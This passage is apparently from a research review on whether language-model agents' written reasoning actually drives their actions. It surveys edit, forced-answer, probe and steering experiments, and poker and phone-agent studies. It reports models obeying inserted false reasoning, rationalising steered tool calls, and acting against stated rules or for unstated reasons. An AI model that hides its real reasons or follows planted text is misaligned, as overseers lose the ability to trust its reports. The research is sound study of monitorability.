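The dots in that table are a filler control. They made no clear difference, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' results with dots on math problems. But in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to use meaningless dots to solve two algorithmic problems that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately. The models learned this only with specially designed training, so the result shows that hidden computation over filler is possible but doesn't show that ordinary agents do it.

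Filler can also change an agent's decisions because it breaks the expected format. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found this with an assistant that decides at each point in a group conversation whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice at about 13% of the decision points. They let Qwen3-8B reason about each decision, then either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral text of the same length. Truncation changed 27.7% of the decisions, and filler changed 40.3%.

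Without reasoning, this model speaks almost all the time, including at 98.9% of the moments when it should be silent. With reasoning, that figure is 23.2%. Nearly all the decisions that changed when the reasoning was edited switched from silence to speaking. Mendi and Bent infer that disrupting the format makes the model return to its default of speaking, whatever the missing words said, so the raw share of decisions that flipped overstates how much the content matters.

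Suppose the refund agent decides 100 cases with its full notes. Cutting every note in half changes 20 decisions, and replacing every note with filler changes 28. Both edits disturb the format, but only the half-notes keep some of the content. Keeping it preserved, on balance,

28 − 20 = 8

decisions, so the content of the first half accounts for 8 percentage points. In *Why2Speak*, the same subtraction gives 12.6 points, which is very unlikely to be chance.

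The subtraction doesn't measure everything the text contributes. Filler removes the content and also disturbs the format, so the 28 changes in the example can't all be attributed to format. The second half of the note may also matter, but its effect can't be separated from the effect of stopping early. A cleaner design would add a condition that keeps the first half and replaces the second with filler.

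Mendi and Bent tried to train a model to rely more on its reasoning by giving it a bonus for correct decisions that changed when they truncated that reasoning. A model can earn this bonus by depending on the presence of a reasoning block instead of its contents. In three training runs, the gap between filler and truncation was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points, no better than the 12.6 before training.

Prompting for reasoning didn't reliably improve the decisions either. GPT-4o did slightly better with it, but GPT-5.1 did worse, speaking at 73.2% of the moments when it should have been silent, compared with 47.3% when it answered directly. The best version of Qwen3-8B was trained to decide without writing any reasoning.

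### Wrong reasoning that the agent follows

An agent can get no benefit from its own reasoning and still follow reasoning that someone else inserts. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 400 situations from the household game ALFWorld. Each situation came with two possible actions, one from an expert player and one that was probably worse, and the model had to choose the better one. It chose with its own reasoning, with no reasoning, and after a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The experimenters inserted this argument as if the model had written it, and the model supplied only the final choice.

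They then repeated the test with a version of the model they had trained on such choices. The training rewarded the model for picking the expert's action, regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning.

| Measure (%) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00 | 86.50 |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25 | 80.75 |
| Correct after the wrong argument | 2.25 | 50.75 |
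| Followed the wrong argument | 81.75 | 28.25 |

The original model followed the inserted argument 81.75% of the time, so the text strongly influenced its choice. In 16% of cases, its output matched neither action. Removing the model's own reasoning made it slightly more accurate, if anything, so its own arguments were no better than a direct answer. A deletion test alone would have wrongly suggested that the text hardly mattered.

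After training, deleting the model's reasoning lowered its score by 5.75 points, to 80.75%, and the wrong argument misled it much less often. Liu and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the trained model's reasoning matters to its choice. The greater resistance to wrong arguments is harder to interpret. The score without reasoning shows that the trained model was far better at the game, and a wrong argument is less likely to sway a model that already favours the right action. On an unfamiliar task, it might be misled as often as before.

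The refund agent faces the same risk whenever text from elsewhere enters its notes. It may base its decision on a confidently worded summary from an earlier session or another agent, such as "the customer is outside the 24-hour window", even if the booking record in front of it shows otherwise.

### Removing one stage of a tradeoff analysis

None of these edits isolates the part of a note that compares costs and benefits. The closest test is an operations management study, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), in which language models played managers in nine published experiments on human decisions. In one experiment, the manager decides how many widgets to stock on each of 25 days. Each widget costs one dollar, and the throw of three dice determines demand.

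Zhang and colleagues had the models reason in labelled stages, such as cost-benefit reasoning, demand analysis and lead-time analysis. They then replaced one stage with a statement that blocked it, for example that demand and forecast information was unknown, and asked for a new decision. They compared the new decisions with those of the human participants using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the model's decisions would have to shift for their distribution to match the human one.

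The cost and cost-benefit stages of reasoning were among the most influential in the widget experiment. In the auction experiments, reasoning about the other bidders mattered more. Single stages often had a larger effect on how closely the decisions resembled human ones than on the average decision. In the five experiments where reasoning as a whole made the models more human-like, many stages did not clearly help on their own, and some made the models less human-like. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stages work in combination. In the other four experiments, some stages helped but the full reasoning did not.

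So a written comparison of costs and benefits can change what a model decides. The score doesn't show whether the decision improves, because it measures resemblance to people, who make systematic mistakes in these experiments. A stage that moved the model towards the most profitable order could therefore count as harmful. Besides removing a stage, the replacement text told the manager that demand is unknown, which may prompt a more cautious order than no text would.

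A simpler test in the same work shows how much the choice of measure matters. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first raised its average order from 9.2 to 10.0 widgets when the manager paid for stock up front, and from 7.9 to 9.5 when customers paid in advance. Both averages moved closer to the human ones, but the gap between the two payment schemes, which the original experiment studied, shrank from about 1.3 widgets to 0.5.

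### Corrected reasoning in a robot and a car

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting a model's wrong reasoning improves its actions. They used two models that write a short piece of reasoning before they act. DeepThinkVLA controls a robot arm and Alpamayo 1.5 drives a car, both in simulation.

For the robot, the experimenters replaced the reasoning throughout 100 episodes with correct reasoning, reasoning with one kind of claim reversed (such as "release" for "grasp"), or gibberish, or removed it entirely. The last column gives the share of edited steps where the gripper's command differed from the one in the original run.

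| Reasoning given to the robot | Tasks completed (%) | Gripper command changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86 | 0 |
| Correct | 89 | 19.1 |
| Reversed claim about what it is holding | 87 | 26.7 |
| Reversed claim about what to do | 91 | 18.8 |
| Gibberish | 90 | 22.2 |
| None | 91 | 18.6 |

The edits clearly changed the gripper commands, but not in the direction the text indicated. Replacing the robot's plan with its opposite changed the commands less than replacing it with gibberish did, and neither edit detectably changed how closely the arm approached its target. None of the differences in task completion was statistically significant, though with 100 episodes the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points.

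Karnik and colleagues also built a second model that estimates, as the reasoning is being written, whether it will turn out correct, and steers the choice of words when the estimate is low. For the robot, this raised the share of correct claims about what it was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%. Task completion barely changed, going from 78.86% to 78.26% over 1,509 episodes, because steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

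The car's driving did change when its written reasoning was replaced. In one scene, it was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its reasoning mentioned the green light for traffic going straight and included an instruction to accelerate. When the experimenters substituted an instruction to stop for the arrow, the car slowed down. Steering the reasoning raised the share that was correct from 75.9% to 90.0%, and on 300 difficult clips the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. On all 888 clips, the fall was small and not significant.

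The difficult clips were those on which the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. A second attempt at such clips will tend to look better even if the method stays the same. But choosing the best of four unsteered pieces of reasoning left the collision rate at 15.33%, so a fresh attempt probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

It is unclear why the two models differ. The robot's developers had trained it partly to strengthen the link between its reasoning and its actions, so such training doesn't guarantee a strong link. A builder who plans to correct an agent's notes while it works should first test whether correcting that agent's notes changes its actions in the right direction. A high flip rate isn't enough evidence of this, because gibberish also produced one.

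### Relevant and irrelevant changes

A good test therefore needs changes that should alter the action and changes that shouldn't. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, combines the two in a single score. The agent picks one of six action codes, such as option A, option B, veto or defer. For each kind of information, the score is

B = P(correct new action | relevant change) − P(action changes | irrelevant change).

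Suppose the refund agent makes the correct new decision in 90% of cases when the booking time changes, but also changes its decision in 5% of cases when only the customer's seat number changes. Its score is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. An agent that picks at random will sometimes choose the correct new action, but it loses those points by also changing its decision when only the seat number changes.

In one experiment, Jia gave two current models either the full description of a situation or only the field that decides the action. Both models chose correctly every time in both conditions. Without that field, accuracy was at most 20.8%. The field contained the code of the action to take, so the models only had to follow it to get a perfect score.

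The models followed the field too readily when it was wrong. When the field came from a different event, gpt-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time. A simple software check that compared the field with the current event and deferred the action if they didn't match cut the rate to 3.3% for both models. The refund agent's software could likewise check that the booking number in a note is the one under discussion before it lets the agent pay.

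Jia also found that the score helps predict whether a model can name the files that need changing to fix a software issue. The test used six models and 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite. A predictor that used the model, the repository, the model's confidence and similar information ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 87.3% of the time. Adding the score raised this to 93.5%. Agents that respond to the right information thus seem to do better at finding the right file, but this analysis didn't cover whether they could then repair it. All of these experiments edit fields supplied to the model rather than reasoning it wrote, so they apply to checkpoints only by analogy.

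### Edits the model would not have written

Inserted text may be unlike anything the model would write at that point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that this makes the usual edits unreliable, because the model can ignore the inserted sentence or return to its original view as it continues reasoning. In the decision tasks they studied, inserted sentences had small and unstable effects compared with those of sentences the model wrote itself.

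Some researchers recommend resampling the reasoning instead of editing it. The experimenter rewinds the agent to just before a sentence, lets it continue many times, and compares the continuations with and without a similar sentence. Suppose a refund agent excused a late customer because "she missed the limit by very little", and the experimenter runs it 100 times from the point before that sentence. The agent writes a similar excuse in 40 runs and pays the refund in 30 of them, or 75%. In the other 60 runs it pays 15 times, or 25%. All the runs start from the same text, and only chance decides which sentence comes next, so the difference of 50 percentage points estimates the effect of writing the excuse there.

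Some of the 15 payments may come from runs in which the agent made the deleted excuse again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues found that important planning statements tend to return after an experimenter removes them, so deleting a sentence once can make it look unimportant. When they resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out, they found that removing such statements had large effects.

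The objection applies less to the locked-file swap, because the model wrote the swapped reasoning, for a history that differed in one fact. But that experiment and the one by Liu and colleagues have the opposite weakness. Both inserted finished reasoning and asked only for the action, so the model had no chance to notice the mistake and correct it. The 39 forbidden moves and the 81.75% show what happens when an agent acts immediately after wrong reasoning. They probably overstate how often a wrong sentence in the middle of its reasoning would mislead it.

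## When in the reasoning the decision is fixed

Experiments that edit an agent's reasoning show that it often follows text it didn't write, but they don't show when it decides on an action if its reasoning is left alone. If the refund agent has already decided to refuse when it starts its note, the note will improve the decision only if something in it makes the agent change that decision. Researchers estimate when a decision is made either by interrupting the reasoning and requiring an answer, or by reading the model's internal activations. Their estimates vary widely with the task and the model, and both methods can be wrong.

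### Forced answering and the commitment point

Forced answering works as follows:

1. The model writes its full reasoning and gives its answer.
2. The experimenter cuts the reasoning off at some point, such as after the third sentence.
3. The experimenter appends a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer.
4. The model has to complete the answer at once, and the experimenter records its choice or the probability of each option.
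5. The experimenter repeats this at many cuts, including one before any reasoning.

The result is a series of forced answers a_0, a_1, …, a_n, where a_0 is the answer without reasoning. The commitment point is the earliest cut after which the forced answer no longer changes:

k* = min{k : a_j = a_k for every j ≥ k}.

Suppose an experimenter cuts off the refund agent's reasoning at every 10% mark. The forced answer is "refuse" at 0 and 10%, "refund" at 20%, "refuse" at 30%, and "refund" from 40% onwards. The commitment point is 40%, although "refund" first appeared at 20%.

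Every series of answers has a commitment point, so only the position of that point is informative. A brief change of answer can move it a long way. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found about three short-lived changes of answer per piece of reasoning on multiple-choice and numerical questions. They therefore also analysed a smoothed series, which ignores a new answer until it has lasted for several sentences. Other researchers define the commitment point differently, so positions from different studies are only roughly comparable.

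### Reading a decision from activations

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for each token. A probe is a small classifier that experimenters train to predict something from those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability:

P(tool call) = σ(w · x),

where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The experimenters train the probe on some decisions and test it on others. If it predicts the eventual action from activations recorded before the reasoning starts, those activations already contain information about the action.

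However, the model may not use that information. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a carry enters a given column of an addition problem. At the end of the prompt, the probes were right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. But when Dalton pushed the activations in the direction the probe had learned, the model's answers didn't measurably shift towards the answers the changed carry would produce.

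A probe may also pick up a property of the question instead of a decision. If a user asks for the weather and the only tool sends emails, a probe can predict "no tool call" just by detecting the mismatch. Late in the reasoning, the text may already state the decision, and the probe may only be detecting that statement. Mendi and Bent warn about this problem and about rare actions. Their assistant should usually stay silent, so a probe that always predicted silence would look accurate.

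Mendi and Bent controlled for these problems and found that the timing depended on how the model had been trained to decide. In a model trained to choose without reasoning, the choice was readable as soon as the model had processed the conversation. In the original model, which reasoned first, the choice became readable only during the reasoning.

### Evidence for early decisions

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for early decisions. It studies whether a model calls a tool, using Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks that include requests no available tool can meet. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing scores 0.5. Just before the first word of reasoning, the probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above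 0.95 in three.

The score fell early in the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The decision predicted before the reasoning matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time. Two-way choices agree about half the time by chance, so this is a strong tendency. However, the reasoning may have changed the outcome in up to a fifth of cases.

To test whether the early signal affects the action, they used steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. They averaged the activations before reasoning separately for cases with and without a tool call, and took the difference, v. They replaced each activation list h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away from one. The table shows the share of 100 decisions that flipped at the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on.

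| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed (%) | Tool call induced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, but the lowest figure in the table isn't 7%. Steering in an unrelated direction flipped no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model.

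In one example, a user asked an assistant to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model said it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted in its reasoning that the tool only adjusts volume, then justified setting the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that the reasoning often rationalised a flipped decision in this way. Two other language models classified the responses. They were told which response was steered and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to label the reasoning as rationalisation.

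The steering result is limited evidence for an early decision because it shows that the direction v affects tool calls, but not that it does so before the reasoning begins. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated v from activations before the reasoning, but they added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote each token. Steering Qwen3-4B also flipped more decisions with reasoning on than off (62% against 29% for induced calls on When2Call), but the longer text may have given the steering more chances to act. Steering only before the first word of reasoning would be a better test.

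Forcing models to answer partway through their reasoning also suggests that they choose tools early. Datta and colleagues cut the reasoning of three Qwen3 models after every sentence and forced an answer each time. When the model had to pick one tool from a fixed list, its answer almost never changed. Across all their datasets, Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries on average. Tool selection lowers that average, so it depends heavily on the mix of tasks. On multiple-choice questions, about half the answers changed even after smoothing.

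Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 tokens after its last change of answer. When the answer never changes, Datta and colleagues' formula counts all the reasoning as coming after the last change, so the average doesn't show how much the model typically writes after changing its answer.

### A sudden jump in confidence

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced a model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning and measured its confidence in that answer. They defined the boundary as the sentence that increased confidence the most. For gpt-oss-20b on math problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so confidence tended to jump at one sentence instead of building up steadily.

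The position of the jump depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, but gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%. After the jump, the models often wrote as if they were still checking or doubting the answer, but the forced answer stayed the same.

Scalena and colleagues also trained a probe to detect the boundary and stopped the reasoning there. This shortened the text by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy, although the typical reduction was as low as 6% for one combination of model and task.

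They excluded cases where the model was already right without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. The positions they report therefore come only from problems on which reasoning helped. Even on those problems, the model had often finished the useful part of its reasoning well before it stopped writing.

To check this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition math problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. When they altered 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The test was somewhat easier for the model when the later numbers were altered, because it still had all its correct earlier work. When the earlier numbers were altered, the experimenters had removed the later text that might have helped it recover. Altering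 half the later numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so errors after the boundary can also mislead the model.

### Evidence for later decisions

On harder questions, accuracy keeps rising until late in the reasoning. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) made five open models answer after each tenth of their reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models scored 31% to 42% without reasoning and 49% to 73% with all of it. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the reasoning, both on GPQA Diamond and on a broader set of exam questions.

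Those gains came mostly from the content of the reasoning. Random tokens of the same length left accuracy close to the level without reasoning, and reasoning taken from another question either did not change accuracy or lowered it. The model's own words in scrambled order raised accuracy by 0.3 to 10.8 points, compared with 18.1 to 33.1 points for the original text. However, on 7% to 11% of the science questions, the answer was right without reasoning but wrong with the full reasoning.

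Decisions came later still in Dalton's arithmetic study. Three versions of Olmo-3-7B, from successive stages of training, added four- and six-digit numbers step by step in writing. Dalton cut the text at natural breaks and gave each partial text to all three versions, asking for the sum. An answer counted as committed only if it was correct at that break and at every later one. Halfway through the text, at most 18.8% of answers were committed in any pairing of writer and reader. At 80% of the text, the highest share was 44.4%.

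Dalton's rule makes commitment look later than the usual definition does, because a model that settles on a wrong sum halfway through never counts as committed. Even at the end, the share that counted as committed was between 40.0% and 84.4%. But a late threshold can't explain why the models could often give the right sum before any written steps, did much worse once the steps began, and recovered near the end. Dalton suggests that a model interrupted in the middle of a column may report a partial result, even if it still has what it needs for the full sum. That seems more plausible than the models settling on the answer, losing it and settling on it again.

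Agents that use tools may also decide gradually. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) restarted agents from different points in their reasoning and found that more of the outcome was already fixed at later points.

### What a forced answer can miss

An interrupted model may give an answer it would not have reached if left to finish. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared forced answers, given at the point of interruption, with free continuations, in which the model resumes from that point and reasons to the end. They ran eight continuations from each point and called an answer recoverable if enough of the continuations were correct.

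For Qwen3-32B on 500 math problems, the correct answer was recoverable on 70% of problems after a tenth of the reasoning, but only 34% of forced answers were right. The forced answer was wrong on 208 of the problems where the correct answer was recoverable, which is more than half of them. The abstract gives the failure rate as 42%, which appears to be 208 as a share of all 500 problems.

One problem was to find the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. All eight continuations reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. Another was to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), where f(x) = 2^x. All eight continuations reached the correct answer, 256, but the forced answer was 4, which is only f(f(1)). In both cases, the model seems to have reported unfinished work.

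The gap between recoverable and forced answers shrank from 54 percentage points 10% of the way through the reasoning to under 5 points at 70%. Early forced answers are therefore much less trustworthy than late ones, though formatting can distort late ones too. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped over the last 10% of its reasoning because the reasoning often ended with a formatted answer box, which biased the forced answer towards option A.

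Wang and Zhu go further and argue that the model "knows" the answer before it can state it. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because each free continuation adds new reasoning, and the model may find the answer only then. Continuations from the first tenth of the reasoning were right 82% of the time, the same as Qwen3-32B's accuracy in a single complete run. Replacing 30% of the tokens in that tenth with random ones lowered the figure by only 2.8 points. Wang and Zhu take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded, but perhaps the model barely needed the opening text and worked out the answer afterwards. Continuations from the bare question would help distinguish these explanations.

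Forced answering can date a decision too late if the interrupted model gives unfinished work as its answer. Free continuation can date it too early if the model would solve the problem from almost any point in its reasoning. If both methods give the same answer when the reasoning is cut at the same point, that is much better evidence that the model has already decided.

### An agent in a grid world

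*The belief-action gap in language model agents* gives the most detailed account of how an agent chooses actions. It tested gpt-oss-20b in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. The agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, moving one cell at a time. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. The experimenters could calculate the best moves exactly.

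They analysed 1,276 decisions, with a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning. They cut each piece of reasoning at up to 80 places, usually 20 tokens apart, and measured the probability of each of the four moves at each cut. The move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter.

The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the preferred move switched six times on average before it. Shorter reasoning settled earlier, at a median of 32% in the shortest quarter of cases and 60% in the longest. The change was gradual, unlike the sudden jumps on math problems. The chance that the preferred move would differ at the next cut fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last. Even when a move had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance of at least one later switch.

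Someone reading the reasoning would have dated most of these decisions too late. In 752 of the 753 cases where the text clearly stated the chosen move, the forced answer had settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier. The text in between did more than repeat the conclusion. After the commitment point, the share of sentences that worked on the solution rose from 25% to 45%, while the share that described the grid fell from 68% to 29%. These shares are approximate because a model labelled the sentences.

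The agent seldom changed its preferred move because it had corrected a fact. At various points in the reasoning, the experimenters asked the model separately about nearby walls, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with one of these answers becoming right or wrong. It went from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all the answers stayed correct. In three decisions the experimenters examined closely, the agent walked into a wall that it correctly reported. A checkpoint that makes an agent restate the facts may therefore do little to improve its choice. Similarly, an accurate table of locks was a poor substitute for reasoning in the locked-file task.

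The gap in the study's title is an attempt to measure this kind of failure. The experimenters used probes to estimate what the agent believed about its situation, and used its past choices to estimate how much it valued each outcome. The gap is then

R = Q(best move) − Q(chosen move),

where Q is the expected value of a move under those estimates. It fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it, so reasoning seems to have brought the agent's moves closer to what it believed and valued. The estimates are rough, though. The fitted values predicted only 45.2% of moves after reasoning and 29.2% before, when guessing among four moves would get 25%.

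### Transplants and single sentences

The experimenters then tested whether the text affected the choice. They put the beginning of the reasoning for one grid, B, after the prompt for another grid, A, in which the agent had made a different move. They did this with 396 pairs of grids, cutting B's reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. In the forced answer, B's move had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the cut, and A's move had 0.13 to 0.17.

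These figures are average probabilities, not the share of decisions that flipped. At the latest cut, B's move was the top choice in 68.9% of the mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% when the reasoning matched the grid. Puzzlingly, at the earliest cut, a tenth of B's reasoning gave B's move a probability of about 0.6 in the wrong grid, although the agent's eventual moves had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning in their own grids. The agent's built-in preference for moving right might partly explain this, depending on which moves the pairs contained.

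The experimenters inserted a single sentence in which the model seemed to check the grid again and conclude that its second choice was correct. This often switched the forced answer to that move. The table shows how often the switch happened, grouped by the probability of the agent's eventual move just before the insertion.

| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the inserted move (%) |
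|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0 |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5 |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the content of an interruption mattered much more than the interruption itself. Telling the agent to disregard transplanted reasoning changed the forced answer in only 5.8% of cases.

Changing the activations was far less effective than changing the text. A probe could estimate how decided the agent was fairly well from the activations at the last 12 tokens. But steering those activations towards a particular move worked only 3.6% of the time, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for those tokens at one layer redirected at most 20.8% of choices. The experimenters note that other edits might work better, so these results don't show that the model ignores the information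 in those activations.

### Why early settling does not make the text idle

The agent settles on a move halfway through its reasoning, yet one sentence near the end can overturn that choice. These findings are compatible because the commitment point describes only the text the agent actually wrote. Nothing after that point in the text changed the preferred move, but a different sentence there might have.

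Suppose the refund agent decides to give a refund 40% of the way through its note, once it has calculated that the booking is 23 hours 20 minutes old. The rest of the note repeats the fare rule and confirms the calculation, so the forced answer stays at "refund". If someone inserts "looking again, the booking is 25 hours old" into the rest of the note, the agent may refuse. In the original run, the later text didn't change the decision because it was consistent with it.

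The text before the commitment point can also produce the decision. In the grid world, the agent started with a weak preference and switched several times as it wrote. On the math problems Scalena and colleagues kept, making enough of the early numbers wrong usually changed the answer. An early commitment point is therefore evidence that the remaining text is unnecessary for that choice, but not that all the reasoning was written to justify a decision already made. That stronger conclusion requires a forced answer that is stable before the reasoning starts, as Datta and colleagues found for tool selection.

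A note written after the decision is fixed may still affect later steps, because the agent carries its notes forward. Kimi-K3's actions often changed when its earlier reasoning was missing. A note written after the refund decision might still determine what the agent tells the customer or whether it checks a second booking.

Like the locked-file swap, the grid-world edits left the model no chance to correct itself. To test how much that matters, Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models partial reasoning in which weaker models had gone wrong. The stronger models often repeated the mistake when forced to answer immediately, but often recovered when they could keep reasoning.

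### From native reasoning to prompted checkpoints

Nearly all of these results concern native reasoning. Dalton's study is an exception. It prompted models to work step by step and found that they committed late. But the models added numbers and used no tools, so the study is weak evidence about how an agent compares refund options in writing. None of these experiments measured a commitment point before and after a prompted tradeoff analysis or self-critique.

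A model that reasons natively before writing a required analysis in its reply may have chosen an action before the analysis begins. The analysis could still change the decision, as the single-sentence experiment suggests, but only if it includes something the native reasoning didn't. Asking the model to look for a specific kind of mistake seems more likely to add something new than asking it to explain its choice. This is a prediction based on the experiments above, which didn't test it.

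The median of 0.49 comes from one model and one grid, with reasoning that typically ran to more than a thousand tokens, so it shouldn't be applied to a short checkpoint. It doesn't show whether the first sentence of a two-sentence note settles the decision. It also doesn't apply to a commitment prompt, which makes an agent state a strategy but doesn't show whether its next action is settled.

Most of these experiments measured when a model settled on a single answer or move, but in a longer task, a coding agent may settle on an approach in its first few steps and spend the next twenty carrying it out. An experimenter can make the agent give its next command at any point, but has no equally simple way to make it reveal its whole approach. The grid-world agent couldn't see its past moves, so that study can't show how much an earlier decision constrains a later one.

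A builder can run a limited version of the test on saved cases. For the refund agent, the builder would copy a run just before the checkpoint, ask one copy to refund or refuse immediately, and let another write the checkpoint first. Each condition needs several copies to allow for chance. A third set that continues without the checkpoint would guard against the misleading answers that an interruption can produce. The test can't find a commitment point inside hidden native reasoning, but it can show whether the decision changes after the checkpoint.

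## Whether agents act as they say and for the reasons they give

The refund agent's note can misrepresent the agent even when every fact about the booking is right. The agent might write that the booking is 23 hours 20 minutes old and the limit is 24 hours but still decide to refuse, so its decision doesn't follow from its reasoning. It might write that it will pay and then issue a refusal, so its action doesn't match its decision. Or it might pay, as it said it would, but for a reason the note leaves out, such as the customer's mention that she writes for a newspaper.

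Anyone who reads the log can spot a decision that contradicts the reasoning or an action that contradicts the decision. They can't see a cause that the agent left out, so researchers usually introduce a known cause and check whether the agent reports it.

### Stated decisions and actions in poker

Wang's *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) used simulated Texas Hold'em poker to measure how often agents contradict their own reasoning and their own decisions. In poker, software can calculate a sensible move for each situation and compare it with the agent's. Four copies of one model, each with a different system prompt, played 200 hands at a table. Wang tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which has built-in reasoning.

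One of the prompts told the agent to think step by step, write its decision on a labelled line such as "DECISION: call", and then give its move in the format the game software reads. Wang used two programs to extract the stated decision: one searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match, and the other read the labelled line. The table shows how often the stated decision contradicted the move and, in brackets, the share of responses each program could read.

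| Model | Decision taken from prose | Decision taken from labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (51%) | 0.7% (95%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (76%) | 1.8% (100%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure (0.7%) | 1.4% (62%) |

The rate from the prose was more than ten times as high because agents mention moves they later reject, and the program often picked one of these rejected moves. The two Haiku figures seem to come from different runs, since the confidence interval around 0.7% fits a later run of 1,928 decisions and the one around 26.4% fits about 200 decisions. Both Flash-Lite figures fit the same run, so they are better evidence that the extraction method caused the difference.

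The low rates are reassuring, but the agent wrote its decision immediately before its move, so it mostly had to repeat itself. The rates don't show that an agent will keep to a strategy it announced ten steps earlier.

Other studies' rates of mismatch between reasoning and action may be unreliable if someone had to infer the agent's decision from its prose. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, studied phone agents that look at a screenshot, write some reasoning, and then tap, type or swipe. On one benchmark, even the largest agents, with 72 billion parameters, wrote reasoning that implied the right action but then took a wrong one in more than 10% of steps. Agents also sometimes took the right action after reasoning that implied a wrong one.

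The phone agents had not stated their decisions in a fixed form, so a separate model inferred each intended action from the reasoning, the history and the screenshot. When the reasoning was vague, that model could work out the right tap from the screenshot and attribute it to the reasoning. Its answers usually matched human labels, but the comparison left out cases where the two human labellers disagreed or couldn't decide. Some of the gap between phone agents and poker agents is probably still real, because a phone agent has to tap the right place on the screen, while a poker agent only has to choose one of four words.

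### From reasoning to decision

To test whether decisions followed from the reasoning, Wang had agents fill in four labelled lines before each move. They gave their equity (the chance of winning the hand), the pot odds, a rule and a decision. Pot odds are the share of the final pot that the player has to pay to stay in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call).

If the pot holds 50 chips and it costs 10 to stay in, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

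In one case, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, and copied out the rule, which required a raise. It then called instead. Its stated reason was that its hand was only of "marginal strength" against several opponents.

Haiku's decisions matched the reference move 62.1% of the time. The table shows the causes of the 653 Haiku errors and 466 DeepSeek-Reasoner errors that Wang could classify.

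| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision broke the written rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close call | 28.8% | 40.1% |

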